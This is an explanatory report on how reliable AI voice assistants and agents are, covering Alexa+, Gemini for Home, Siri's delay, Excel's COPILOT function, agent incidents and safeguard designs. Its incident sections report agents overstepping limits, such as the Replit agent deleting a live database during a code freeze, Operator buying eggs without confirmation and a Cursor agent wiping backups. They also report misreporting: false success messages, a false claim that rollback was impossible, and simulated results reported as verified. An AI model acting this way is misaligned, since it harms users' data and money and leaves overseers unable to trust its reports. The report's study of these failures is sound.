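*Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (Del Rey, 2025) describes the Spotify failure. Del Rey checked whether the music was playing on an older speaker downstairs, found it silent, and gave up after about ten minutes in the Alexa app. When Del Rey asked Alexa+ to speak more slowly, it kept speeding up for several minutes, confirming each change.

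In the cost formula, a false report lowers the share of failures that people notice and increases the effort of repairing those they do notice, because they start looking in the wrong place. Anyone in the room can hear that a report about music or speech is false, but a false report that the front door is locked could go unnoticed all night.

People outside the company often can't tell which step failed. When Roose asked Alexa+ to cancel an alarm, it did nothing. It might have misheard him, misinterpreted the request or written a faulty call. When Tuohy asked it to control a fan, its reply of "Sure" implied that the fan would stop after 15 minutes, so that failure could count as a false report as well as a failed call. The Verge article also describes a coffee machine for which Alexa+ explained its failure differently almost every time, so its explanations didn't help identify the faulty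 step.

Over several months in Tuohy's home, Alexa+ never made the more alarming kind of error, such as unlocking a door or turning up the heat unprompted. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices division, had said the company worked hard to prevent this. Letting ordinary software carry out the commands probably helps, though not with misread requests such as Thalberg's.

### Why the favorable reviews can also be right

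With Alexa+, the Consumer Reports reviewer could say "turn on the light over the sink" without remembering the light's official name. When he remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. It could also set the lights, thermostat and blinds from a single request, and it understood his son almost every time.

Routines improved the most. The old app made him fill in "if, then" statements and a lot of checkboxes. With the new version, he asked Alexa+ to turn on the backyard lights when a camera detected motion in the middle of the night, and it created a routine that does this between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

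He also found plenty of faults. For weeks Alexa+ didn't recognize a motorized curtain he had added to the app, though Apple's much simpler Siri could open it flawlessly. Alexa+ also recalled a pie recipe perfectly, but two weeks later it couldn't find the recipe without several hints. Even so, he stopped moving his devices away from Alexa and began talking to his speakers much more often.

These results are compatible with Roose's and Thalberg's, because the three men saved different amounts of time. Roose already knew how to cancel an alarm, so more flexible phrasing saved him no time to make up for the new failures. Some requests even took longer. Tuohy waited more than ten seconds for a song or a weather report, though lights and the thermostat responded fast enough.

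Panay told Del Rey that one spoken sentence could replace at least 18 steps in the app when setting up a routine. Suppose that building a routine by hand takes 180 seconds, while asking for it and checking the result takes 30. If the attempt fails, the user spends another 210 seconds, 30 to delete the faulty routine and 180 to build it by hand. Asking therefore saves time on average as long as fewer than about 71% of attempts fail. This assumes that the user notices the fault. A routine with an unnoticed mistake could turn on the wrong lights every night.

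The son gained for a different reason, because the old Alexa had misunderstood so many of his requests.

But Alexa+ replaces the whole assistant at once, so a household can't adopt the new routines and keep the old alarms. Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Verge that the new technology will never match the old at basic commands, and that the question is whether its wider range of abilities makes up for this. It won't for a family that only sets timers, though it may for others.

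Amazon could avoid part of this trade-off by sending familiar phrases straight to fixed rules. The article, for which Riedl and Jain were interviewed, concludes that companies could make the new assistants do almost exactly what the old ones did, but that this would take a lot of work most of them may not want to do. Riedl thinks the companies are more interested in chaining services together, which the old technology could not do.

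### Alexa+ in 2026

Alexa+ became available to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Tuohy reports in *Amazon rolls out Alexa Plus nationwide and launches a new free tier* that Prime members received it on their Echo devices as a software upgrade, which they could decline or later reverse. Storyboard18 reports that users were divided over automatic upgrades, and that some found Alexa+ noticeably slower even for lights and timers. TechRadar found users who loved the change, particularly for controlling their homes.

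Amazon (2026) reports that tens of millions of people joined the early trial and that customers use Alexa+ more than twice as much as the old assistant. This is good evidence that many people find it useful or entertaining, but weak evidence that it is reliable, because longer conversations and repeated attempts also increase usage. Tuohy's struggle with the fan produced a dozen interactions where the old Alexa would have needed one.

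Some users still had trouble playing music. BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* describes a user who asked Alexa for a song by Lucy Dacus. Alexa searched YouTube for the whole phrase "Play a song by Lucy Dacus" instead of playing one. A request for Charli XCX produced an unrelated song by another artist.

Wilmot (2026), in *Alexa+ just got a major free update*, reports that a July update expanded the range of smart-home controls. Thalberg still reported basic failures in a review published in November. However, Thalberg used an early-access version in Germany, where Alexa+ arrived later than in the United States, so the review may not reflect how well the American version worked by then.

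### Gemini for Home

Google began a similar replacement in October 2025. In its launch announcement, it introduced Gemini for Home, in early access, as the successor to Google Assistant on speakers and smart displays. A more tightly constrained system controls home devices, and a more powerful one, Gemini Live, handles open conversation. Anish Kattukaran, who leads the Google Home product, told The Verge that Google eventually wants Gemini Live to run everything.

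Google's customers have less choice than Amazon's. Once a household switches to Gemini for Home, it can't return to Google Assistant, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. If alarms become less reliable after the switch, the household has to wait for a fix or use another device.

Google does publish unusually detailed release notes, which give a partial record of what went wrong. These are some of the problems it announced it had fixed or reduced in 2026:

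| Month | Problem |
|---|---|
| April | Other commands interfered with users' own routines |
| May | Gemini mixed up a.m. and p.m. when setting alarms |
| May | Gemini wrongly claimed that it couldn't play music or control lights |
| September | Users had trouble setting alarms |
| October | Gemini complained of misunderstanding commands that nobody had given |
| November | Gemini forgot which lights the user had just turned off |
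| November | Gemini insisted that nothing was playing when asked to stop the music |

The April and May entries come from Google (2026). The later ones come from Android Authority's *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (2026), Schenck's *Google is cleaning up Home’s messiest bugs* (2026), and Keverenge's *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (2026).

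Del Rey's Alexa+ reported success when it had failed. In two of Gemini's errors, the assistant instead wrongly said that it couldn't control the lights or that nothing was playing while music was on. Such errors are usually less harmful because the user can tell that the task wasn't done and can, for example, walk to the light switch.

The alarm error is the worst in the table, although setting an alarm is one of the simplest things a voice assistant does. Someone who asks at night for a 7 o'clock alarm and gets one for 7 p.m. won't find out until they have overslept. Suppose asking aloud saves 10 seconds over setting the alarm on a phone, and oversleeping wastes an hour. The break-even failure rate is 10/3,600, or about 0.28%. For someone who sets one alarm every working day, that is about one wrong alarm every 17 months, whereas voice control of the kitchen light could fail far more often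 and still be worth having.

A list of fixes doesn't show how common each problem was. Google announced improvements to timers or alarms in at least five months of 2026, including those reported in Android Authority's *Your Gemini for Home timers and alarms are getting smarter* (2026). That could mean the failures were hard to fix, or that Google kept making a working feature faster. Several of the changes improved speed, such as an April update that made commands for lights and plugs up to 1.5 seconds faster. Google also warns that Gemini helps write the release notes and that they may need correcting.

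Gemini for Home was still in early access in late 2026. In June, Pero (2026), in *Google Home Speaker Review*, praised the hardware of Google's new speaker but called the assistant "still deflating". On November 12, Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*, described turning off lights and setting timers as "recurring headaches" across Google's smart-home products. Less than two weeks later, in the article on the November fixes, Keverenge wrote that some users were warming to the assistant, particularly because it was faster. Google plans to retire Google Assistant from smart-home devices in August 2027, so it has less than a year to fix the remaining problems.

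### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate from this

Even a careful reviewer sees only a small sample. Someone who gives an assistant 20 commands a day for a week gives it 140. If the assistant fails 1% of the time, about a quarter of such reviewers will see no failures and about a sixth will see three or more, so two careful reviewers could write opposite reviews of the same product.

Reviewers also have unusual homes. The Consumer Reports reviewer has more than 70 connected devices, so a model has many more chances to confuse one with another than it would in a flat with three lamps. But he knows how these systems work and can probably find a wording that works faster than most people could. Online forums are also a biased sample, because someone whose lights came on as usual has little reason to post.

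Comparing the new assistants with the old ones is harder still. Roose had years of experience with the old Alexa, but no count of how often it had failed. People's standards also rise over time, as the votes on unchanged language models showed. Jain has found in his research that newer smart-home assistants are less reliable. This is better evidence than a reviewer's memory, though The Verge's article doesn't give his figures.

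Amazon and Google have records from millions of homes before and after the change that could settle much of this question. However, Amazon's announcement of Alexa+ reports how much people use it but not how often it fails. The share of customers who went back to the old Alexa after an error would be particularly useful, because they had a working alternative. Google can't produce an equivalent figure because its customers can't go back.

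In May 2026 Google began showing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons after most voice requests on its smart displays. The ratings should help Google find failures that users notice at once. They would almost never show that the assistant had mixed up a.m. and p.m. when setting an alarm, because the user would rate the request the night before the alarm failed to ring.

### The failure rate Apple wouldn't ship

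Apple is the exception, because a success rate was reported for a product it decided to hold back. In June 2024 the company announced a version of Siri that would know about the user's personal context and take actions inside apps. In March 2025 Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported on an internal meeting about why it was late. Robby Walker, a senior director at Apple, told staff that the technology worked properly only "two-thirds to 80% of the time", according to the passage of Gurman's report reproduced in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025).

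Tom's Guide's *Siri 2.0 features reportedly only working ‘two-thirds to 80% of the time’* and articles in many other outlets all relied on Bloomberg's report for that figure. Bloomberg's report omits which requests Apple tested and what counted as working properly. The range could reflect different features, different tests or a rough estimate.

Apple executives later confirmed the reason for the delay publicly but gave no numbers. Fortune (2025) reports that Craig Federighi, who leads Apple's software, told its developer conference in June 2025 that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar". In an interview that The Verge covered, he said Apple had wanted Siri to be "really, really reliable". Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, said that shipping it would have meant "an error rate that we felt was unacceptable".

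Together, the leak and the statements suggest that Apple's limit for these features was a failure rate below 20%, but they don't show how far below. If a task needed three such actions in a row and each failed independently, it would succeed 51% of the time when each action had an 80% success rate, and 30% of the time when each had a two-thirds success rate.

The email-filing command, whose mistakes were easy to fix, had a break-even failure rate of 20%. The new Siri was supposed to act inside people's apps, using their personal information. If it sent a message to the wrong person, the user might be unable to take it back, so a much lower limit on its failure rate would be reasonable.

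9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri* argues that Roose's experience supports Apple's decision to start again on Siri. Apple had reportedly tried to merge Siri's existing rules with a language model, much as Amazon did with Alexa, before abandoning that approach and setting a new target of spring 2026.

Apple's delay also left its customers without the conversational routines that Amazon's customers were already using. In late 2025 the old Siri still reliably turned on the lights for anyone who used the exact name, but The Verge's article described it as stuck in the last decade of voice assistants. Amazon also learned about failures from millions of homes, while Apple had to find them itself. Which company chose better depends on how quickly the early failures disappear and how many people stop using the assistant before then.

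### A model inside a spreadsheet cell

Spreadsheet formulas are among the strictest fixed actions in office software. In August 2025, Microsoft released a test version of an Excel formula that called a language model instead of running a fixed calculation.

For example, a user could type =COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100) to sort customer comments into positive and negative. Excel sent the instruction and the contents of those cells to a model on Microsoft's servers and put the answer in the sheet. In its original documentation, Microsoft recommended the function for summarizing, classifying and generating text.

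Microsoft also advised people not to use the model for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility", and recommended ordinary formulas such as SUM, AVERAGE and IF instead. It recommended Excel's own lookup function for finding values in a table, and warned against using the model for financial reports or legal documents. The result could change whenever Excel recalculated the cell or Microsoft updated the model.

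Bastick (2025) remarked in *Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function*, written for the British accountancy body ICAEW, that almost every spreadsheet task requires accuracy and reproducibility. Bastick gave the function the starting sales and growth rates of five products and asked for a five-year forecast. The table looked professional, but one cell read 22,517 instead of 22,497, and every number in the final year was wrong.

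The error in that cell is less than 0.1%, which makes it harder to catch than a large one. The cell contained only the request, with no calculation to inspect. To check the 25 numbers, an analyst would have to build the forecast with ordinary formulas, so the function saves no work on this task even when its output is correct.

Classifying comments is different because no ordinary formula can do it well, so without a model somebody would have to read all 99 comments in the example. A model that misjudges a few of them could still be worthwhile if the user only wants to know whether customers are broadly happy, but it would be a poor choice if each negative comment triggered a refund. Microsoft's advice therefore roughly follows the break-even rule, since Microsoft recommends the model where it saves a lot of work and its errors usually do little harm.

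The documentation suggested copying the cells and pasting them back as plain values to stop the results from changing. This makes the output permanent, including any wrong labels.

Microsoft also limited use to 100 calls every ten minutes and, according to Bastick, 300 an hour, so a column of 1,000 separate formulas would have taken more than three hours. One formula could cover a whole range, but Bastick reports that Microsoft was still working on a fault that could leave rows out of large results. If a label were dropped from the middle of a list without leaving a gap, every label below it would appear beside the wrong comment.

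Microsoft withdrew Excel's COPILOT function on September 14, 2026, while it was still in preview. Microsoft's notice, *COPILOT Function*, gives no reason, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the function failed too often. Existing results stay in the workbook until their cells recalculate. The cells then show the error #NAME? because Excel no longer recognizes the formula.

Microsoft now directs users to the Copilot pane beside the sheet, where they can ask for many of the same things in ordinary language, such as classifying the comments in B2:B100 and putting the results in a new column. The model may make the same mistakes there, but it runs when someone makes a request, and that person can check the new column before anyone else relies on it. A formula, by contrast, runs again whenever Excel recalculates it, possibly months later and in front of a colleague who doesn't know that a model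 produced the number.

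## Incident reports and records of failed agent runs

Google's release notes and the reviews of Alexa+ mostly describe small failures, such as switching the wrong light or failing to start a song. Accounts of single incidents cover more serious failures, and often explain what the user asked for, what the model did instead, and how much of the damage could be repaired.

### Replit and the deleted database

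In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. By the ninth day he had told it there was a "code and action freeze", meaning it should change nothing without permission.

SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters, but The Stack points out that Lemkin didn't post his exact prompts. In a video quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the eleven warnings come up after a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. So it is unclear how many of the warnings were about the freeze.

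When some database queries came back empty during the freeze, the agent responded by running destructive commands. These deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin hadn't realized that the app used the same database for testing and live data. If testing had used a separate copy, the same commands would have done no lasting harm.

Lemkin received no alert about the loss and discovered it on July 18, when he came back to the project after a break. The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. On July 19 Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Replit's introductory documentation already described rollbacks, but the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

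This false report could have done more damage than the one about Spotify, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. It is also a reason to distrust the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". SaaStr accuses the agent of lying to hide the deletion, but the messages show only that its statements were false, not why the model produced them.

NDTV reported that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within days the company began separating test databases from live ones. It also gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a planning mode that doesn't change code. Replit now says that the agent can't modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. The agent can still change the structure of the test database, for example by removing a column, and publishing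 the app applies that change to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them.

None of this enforced a freeze. On July 20 Lemkin wrote that there was no way to enforce one, and seconds later the agent violated another freeze. His freeze was a model-driven command, a sentence the model had to interpret and follow every time it acted. Separate databases instead protect the live data with a fixed permission.

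The Stack was less sympathetic. It called "production" a grand word for a hastily built pet project and suggested that Lemkin should have read the documentation. The criticism is fair about the size of the loss, but Replit was selling the tool to people with no coding skills, who were unlikely to know that they needed two databases.

### Operator and the eggs

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser on the user's behalf. Geoffrey Fowler tested it for The Washington Post in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He also logged in to his grocery delivery services, which gave Operator access to the credit cards saved there.

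Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, which may have made the difference between pricing an order and placing one less clear. Operator switched to another service, Instacart, and bought a dozen for $13.19. A tip and fees brought the total to $31.43.

Fowler had walked away from his computer and learned of the purchase a few minutes later from his credit card app. Operator also reported it, but gave the total as $19.68. The card alert was more useful because it didn't depend on the model's account of what it had done, but the eggs still arrived.

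Operator was supposed to ask before buying anything. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published before the incident, shows that the company knew this safeguard was imperfect. Without safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 prompts that resembled expected use. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. In a separate test of 607 risky tasks, the model with safeguards asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

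If 5% of tasks lead to a serious error and Operator doesn't ask the user first in 8% of those cases, then about one task in 250 ends in a serious error that the user had no chance to stop. If 10,000 people each gave Operator one task, this would happen to about 40 of them. The estimate assumes that users catch every error they are asked about and that the two kinds of failure are independent. It is also rough because five errors in 100 trials are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

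OpenAI told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally" failed to ask, and that it had begun tightening the confirmation requirements and improving the detection of ambiguous requests. In May it replaced the underlying model. OpenAI (2025) reports that the new version asked for confirmation 94% of the time in the same test, and every time for financial transactions. The report doesn't give the number of financial transactions. If the 607 tasks were spread evenly over the test's 20 categories, each would have about 30, and 30 successes in a row suggest only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

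OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers the product that followed in July. That agent also asked for confirmation before every financial transaction. Its overall rate was 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of scoring errors. The same page lists the original Operator at 90.8% and its May replacement at 92.1%. So OpenAI seems to have fixed the kind of failure that made the news, while the overall rate hardly changed.

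### A database and its backups

Lemkin and Fowler both had limited losses. lifeof_jer describes a more destructive accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's live database, and the same command to the hosting provider, Railway, deleted all the backups of that storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a supervisor to read the command, understand it and intervene.

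Replit's saved versions survived because the agent's commands didn't reach them. In the 2026 case, one command removed both the data and the nearest copies, so recovery depended on whether the company had others elsewhere. One programmer discussing the post on a FreeBSD forum keeps six copies of a project, most of them where the agent can't access them. Another replied that a large database is harder to protect than a folder of code because every new transaction goes into it. A copy from last night would lack today's orders.

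The party that lost the data wrote the post and blames failures at two vendors, so the post is better evidence of what disappeared than of who was at fault. The agent's "confession" listed the safety rules it had broken. As with the Replit agent's messages, a model wrote the confession after the event, so it doesn't establish why the deletion happened. But if the list was accurate, the agent had the rules and deleted the data anyway.

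### How long errors stay hidden

A complete log of a run can show when the error began, whereas a news report usually starts when somebody notices the damage. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs in November 2026 and defined the fault in each as the earliest mistake whose consequences carried through to the final failure. The fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run and took most of the run to become noticeable.

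The runs came from six systems, but the timing data come from the 88 in Who&When, a public collection of runs in which agents tried to answer research questions. Most errors surfaced fairly soon, with a typical delay of 5.5 steps, but a few stayed hidden much longer, which raised the average to 17.9. The longest delay was 126 steps.

The two systems in that collection failed in different ways:

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
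|---|---|---|
| Failed runs examined | 29 | 59 |
| Typical number of steps from fault to symptom | 18 | 5 |
| Runs that began to go wrong with an invented fact or result | 7% | 39% |
| Runs with evidence against the error before the failure | 90% | 64% |
| Runs in which an agent or tool flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |

Across all 95 runs, the most common fault was that the agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision (42%). The second most common was that the agent made something up (26%). In some of these cases, it gave a tool a dummy value such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", and the tool reported success.

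A lack of information rarely caused the delays. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the error was introduced. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of the 68 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to check some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

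Noticing a problem didn't help the agents much either, because they usually made a new plan that kept the false belief and ended up in the same loop. For the same reason, restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. Lemkin had a similar experience. The rollback recovered his data, but the agent went on breaking freezes.

The 35 may be optimistic for office work. The agents in these runs answered questions or wrote programs in isolated test environments, and none of them changed a system that other people use. An agent doing office work might send an email, and returning the agent to an earlier state would not undo that.

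### How far to trust the annotations

The language model Claude annotated the runs. A separate copy read each log in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, citing particular steps. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 runs. Wang and colleagues haven't measured how often human annotators would agree with it, but they compared its results with existing human labels for the step that decided each failure. Claude's choice was within one step of the human label in 52 of the 88 runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier choice isn't necessarily an error, because the human labels mark the step where a correction would have saved the run, which can come after the first mistake.

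Human labels can be misleading too. Wang and colleagues searched all 58 Magentic-One logs in the collection and found that 26 runs ended when a content filter shut down the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed a different agent for 21 of those 25 failures. Someone relying on their labels might try to improve a web-search agent when the fault lay in the surrounding software. This finding came from a text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgment.

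### Two changes in 98 actions

The agent that renamed an account to "Alex Turner", described earlier, comes from a different collection of runs, set in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask Turner where to find some code, copy it and start a server. It could rename accounts because it was logged in to the company chat as an administrator.

The run lasted 22 minutes and included 98 actions, but only two, the name change and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Most of the rest was waiting, which did no harm itself but resulted from the false belief that Turner had received the question. Two of the agent's observations showed that something was wrong, but the agent acted on neither. A tester who checked each action for damage would find a problem in about 2% of them, even though the agent achieved nothing.

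Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name. To repair the damage, someone would have needed a list of the changes the agent had made to shared systems. The number of these changes is also a better guide to how much harm a run can do than the number of steps. For example, a run of 98 searches may be safer than a single command that can delete a database and its backups.

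### What severe cases add to an average

Rabanser and colleagues cite the Replit and Operator incidents as examples of agents that seemed capable in internal tests and failed in use. Their safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) on 4% of tasks or a severe one (severity 1), such as deleting a database, on 1%. A case report shows what a severe violation involves, which helps a designer estimate the cost of a failure in the break-even formula.

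Suppose an agent saves an hour each time it changes an app, but can delete 2,400 records, as happened to Lemkin. If someone has to re-enter them at five minutes each, the repair takes 200 hours, and the agent is worth using only if this happens on fewer than 0.5% of changes. If a rollback repairs the damage in two hours, the break-even rate is 50%. Lemkin believed that a rollback was impossible, which could have led him to re-enter the records by hand when a rollback would have restored them.

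A deletion also does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. A rollback in Replit discards everything done since the saved version, including the user's own work. A user who notices a deletion after ten minutes loses ten minutes of work by rolling back, but after a week they have to choose between recovering the records and keeping the week's changes.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

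An incident report includes at most some of the failures and omits the number of attempts, so a reader can't calculate a failure rate from it. Lemkin's posts are equally compatible with one deletion in 100 code freezes (1%) and one in a million (0.0001%).

Fowler's article mentions four tasks that Operator handled at least moderately well, such as booking a restaurant, and four that it failed. Its failure rate can't be estimated from these counts, because he doesn't say how many tasks he tried, and a journalist naturally writes about the interesting ones.

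The count of failures is incomplete too. Lemkin could publicize his on social media, where he had an audience, and Fowler was writing for a national newspaper. Someone who loses a hobby project may only complain to customer support, and someone who never notices an error can't report it. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database records the egg purchase, the companies involved and the safeguard that failed, but it doesn't include the number of purchases Operator made correctly. Readers could calculate the failure rate if OpenAI published the number of purchases and how many went through without a confirmation.

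A collection of only failures has the same problem. Suppose the 95 failed runs came from a larger set that also included 600 successful runs in which an agent found evidence of a mistake and corrected it. Agents would then have ignored such evidence in 60 of 668 runs (9%), rather than the 60 of 68 (88%) that the failures alone suggest.

A single incident can still disprove a claim that something is impossible. Aviation requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and one counterexample shows that a design breaks this rule. By the same standard, one deletion showed that Replit's agent had too much access, however rarely it misused that access. But a lack of further reports would be weak evidence that the problem had gone away, because such accidents might simply have stopped being news.

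## Tests of confirmation, undo and fixed execution

Restricting an agent's access, as Replit did, is one of several ways to make an unreliable model usable without improving the model. Ordinary code can stop some errors before they take effect, which lowers the failure rate. Other designs make errors easier to notice or reverse, which reduces C, the average cost of a failure in the break-even formula, so users can tolerate more failures.

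### One request, from speech to device

Hewitt (2026), in *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis, built a voice assistant in which the language model never controls a device directly. In one test recording, someone asks it to set the air conditioning to 95. The request goes through four steps:

1. Speech software turns the recording into text.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5, receives the text and a list of the home's devices with their current settings. It writes a short command that turns on the air conditioning and sets the temperature to 95.
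3. A fixed program called the gatekeeper compares the command with a file of permitted devices, settings and values. The air conditioning accepts 14 to 35 degrees, so the gatekeeper rejects the temperature.
4. Ordinary code sends any approved changes to the devices.

The gatekeeper checks each setting separately, so it can allow only part of a command. Here it could turn on the air conditioning and leave the temperature setting unchanged.

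The model also writes the sentence that the assistant reads aloud, and writes it before the check. Unless the software replaces that sentence after a rejection, the assistant could announce a temperature it never set, much as Alexa+ announced music that wasn't playing.

Hewitt played 390 recorded commands through a laptop to a microphone 40 cm away, with small lights standing in for the household devices, and tested two sizes of the model:

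| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct devices chosen | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| Correct settings before the check | 72.1% | 78.5% |
| Correct result after the check | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Commands blocked | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| Average delay | 2.0 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

The check doesn't account for the whole difference between the second and third rows, because Hewitt scored them differently. For the final result, Hewitt also removed forbidden changes from the list of expected changes. A request for 95 degrees therefore counts as a success if the temperature stays where it was, so fewer than 82% of speakers may have got what they asked for.

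### What the gatekeeper catches and misses

Hewitt sorted 35 of the larger model's blocked commands by type of error. In 16, the model chose an option the device didn't have, such as "locked" for a window that could only be open or closed. In 12 it invented a setting, in 5 it chose a number outside the permitted range, and in 2 it invented a device, such as a window in the guest room.

Blocking these commands protects the devices and helps keep the assistant's record of the home's state accurate. The assistant gives this record to the model with every request, so if it wrongly listed the window as locked, the model would start its next task with incorrect information.

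The larger model still produced the wrong result for 70 of the 390 commands. Only 36 commands were blocked, so at least 34 of the failures didn't involve a block. In some of these, the model may have wrongly done nothing, and in others it may have written a valid command that the speaker didn't want.

In an earlier test without the gatekeeper, the model was told to guard the home. It turned on the security camera, locked the front door and set the garage door to "unlocked". It reported, "Enabled security measures to guard the home." A check of permitted values would have missed this serious error, because "unlocked" is a valid setting for a garage door.

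Hewitt suggests adding rules about combinations, such as a rule that nobody can disable the security system at night. These rules would help, but someone has to think of each one in advance. A rule that "guard the home" always means locking every door would turn the request back into a fixed command.

Strict checks also reject commands that are nearly right. The person who asked to lock the window probably wanted it closed. Hewitt proposes several ways to repair such commands, including moving a number to the nearest permitted value. That would set the air conditioning to 35 degrees, replacing a harmless refusal with a valid command that could make the room very hot. Sending the error back to the model for another attempt would take longer but wouldn't require a guess.

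Users can also correct the model. When someone asked the assistant to "enable arming", the model switched on the alarm clock. After the correction "arming relates to security", it turned on the camera and locked both doors. One sentence was enough in most of the examples Hewitt selected, but one correction about a washing machine left it switched on and still paused. Correction reduces the harm from an error only if the user notices the error, and the owner of the unlocked garage might not notice.

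### Asking for a result instead of a series of clicks

The same division of work can help agents that operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking. To make every slide in a PowerPoint presentation blue, such an agent must click "Design", "Format Background", "Solid fill", "Fill Color", "Blue" and "Apply to All". A wrong click at any point can spoil the steps after it.

Wang, Li and Chen (2026), in *From Imperative to Declarative*, built an interface that lets the model name only the final controls, such as "Blue" and "Apply to All", while fixed code finds and clicks through the menus to reach them. The model can also request a state directly, such as a scrollbar at 80%, instead of dragging the bar and checking where it landed. Such an interface is called declarative because the model specifies the result and the code determines how to produce it.

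The researchers gave agents 27 tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, three times each. The steps are calls to the model, averaged over successful runs:

| Model and interface | Success | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, clicks only | 44.4% | 8.16 |
| GPT-5, clicks and a map of the menus | 42.0% | 8.41 |
| GPT-5, declarative interface | 74.1% | 4.61 |
| GPT-5-mini, clicks only | 17.3% | 7.14 |
| GPT-5-mini, declarative interface | 43.2% | 4.43 |

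Giving GPT-5 a map of the menus didn't help, so the improvement came from letting code do the clicking. Every run includes three steps of fixed overhead, and the remaining steps fell from about 5.2 to 1.6. On tasks that GPT-5 solved with all three setups, the total fell from 7.94 steps to 4.60, so the saving isn't just a result of counting different tasks.

The remaining failures were mostly misunderstandings, because fixed code can reliably press the button the model chooses but can't ensure that it's the right one. With clicks only, 45 of GPT-5's 81 runs failed, and in 21 of those the agent couldn't find a control or made a mistake in an action such as a drag. With the declarative interface, 21 runs failed, and in 17 of those the task was ambiguous or the model misunderstood the task or a control. For example, it didn't account for an Excel formatting rule also coloring blank cells.

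A failure rate of one in four is also far too high for most commands that a button already performs. To set up the interface, software spends up to three hours exploring each program, and a person spends about a day and a half on the parts the software can't handle. The resulting map fits only one version of the program, and web pages change too often for this kind of map.

Fixed code can also cause harm. If an open window is in the way, the code closes it by pressing "OK" if it can, and "Cancel" only as a last resort. Pressing "OK" saves changes that the user may have wanted to discard. But a developer can find that rule by reading the code and change it once for everyone.

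### Letting the model vary within limits

In October 2026 Mandl and colleagues proposed a general version of these designs. They let a model work freely inside a bounded region, which they call a Deterministic Envelope. Its output counts as a result only after it passes a check at the exit. The designer fixes the conditions of that check before the run, and the model can't change them.

In one example, an agent adds a check of bank account numbers to a payment program. The new code must reject invalid numbers, pass the existing tests, use only approved software libraries and change files in only one folder. The first run meets all four conditions and is accepted. The second uses an unapproved library, so it is rejected even though its code may work. The third produces quite different code from the first but is also accepted, because it meets the same conditions.

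But the exit check covers only what someone thought to check. If nobody specified whether account numbers can contain lowercase letters, two runs could pass the same check and still treat the same customer differently.

How strict the check should be depends on how easily someone can verify the result and reverse its effects. The table summarizes their advice, with examples added for illustration:

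| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Automatic check: dimming a light | Spot checks or later review: sorting customer comments |
| Irreversible | Strict check before the action: paying an invoice | Human approval, or no model: sending legal advice |

Mandl and colleagues haven't tested the proposal and describe it as conceptual. Nobody has measured whether it prevents more errors than simpler designs or how much work the extra checks create.

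An experiment by Dhage repeated agents' runs on regulated tasks. Restricting the order of steps, forcing the choice of tool and checking the final output had mixed effects on how similar the runs were. When software also checked the format of the agent's plan before the agent used any tools, most setups became fully reproducible. This check makes an agent more consistent, but the agent can still produce the same wrong plan every time if the format is correct.

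### How often agents ask first

A confirmation prompt lets a person check an action, but only if the agent asks. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked about 91% of the time overall, and more often where mistakes matter most. It asked before 99.9% of high-stakes messages and before every change to permissions, such as who can open a shared document.

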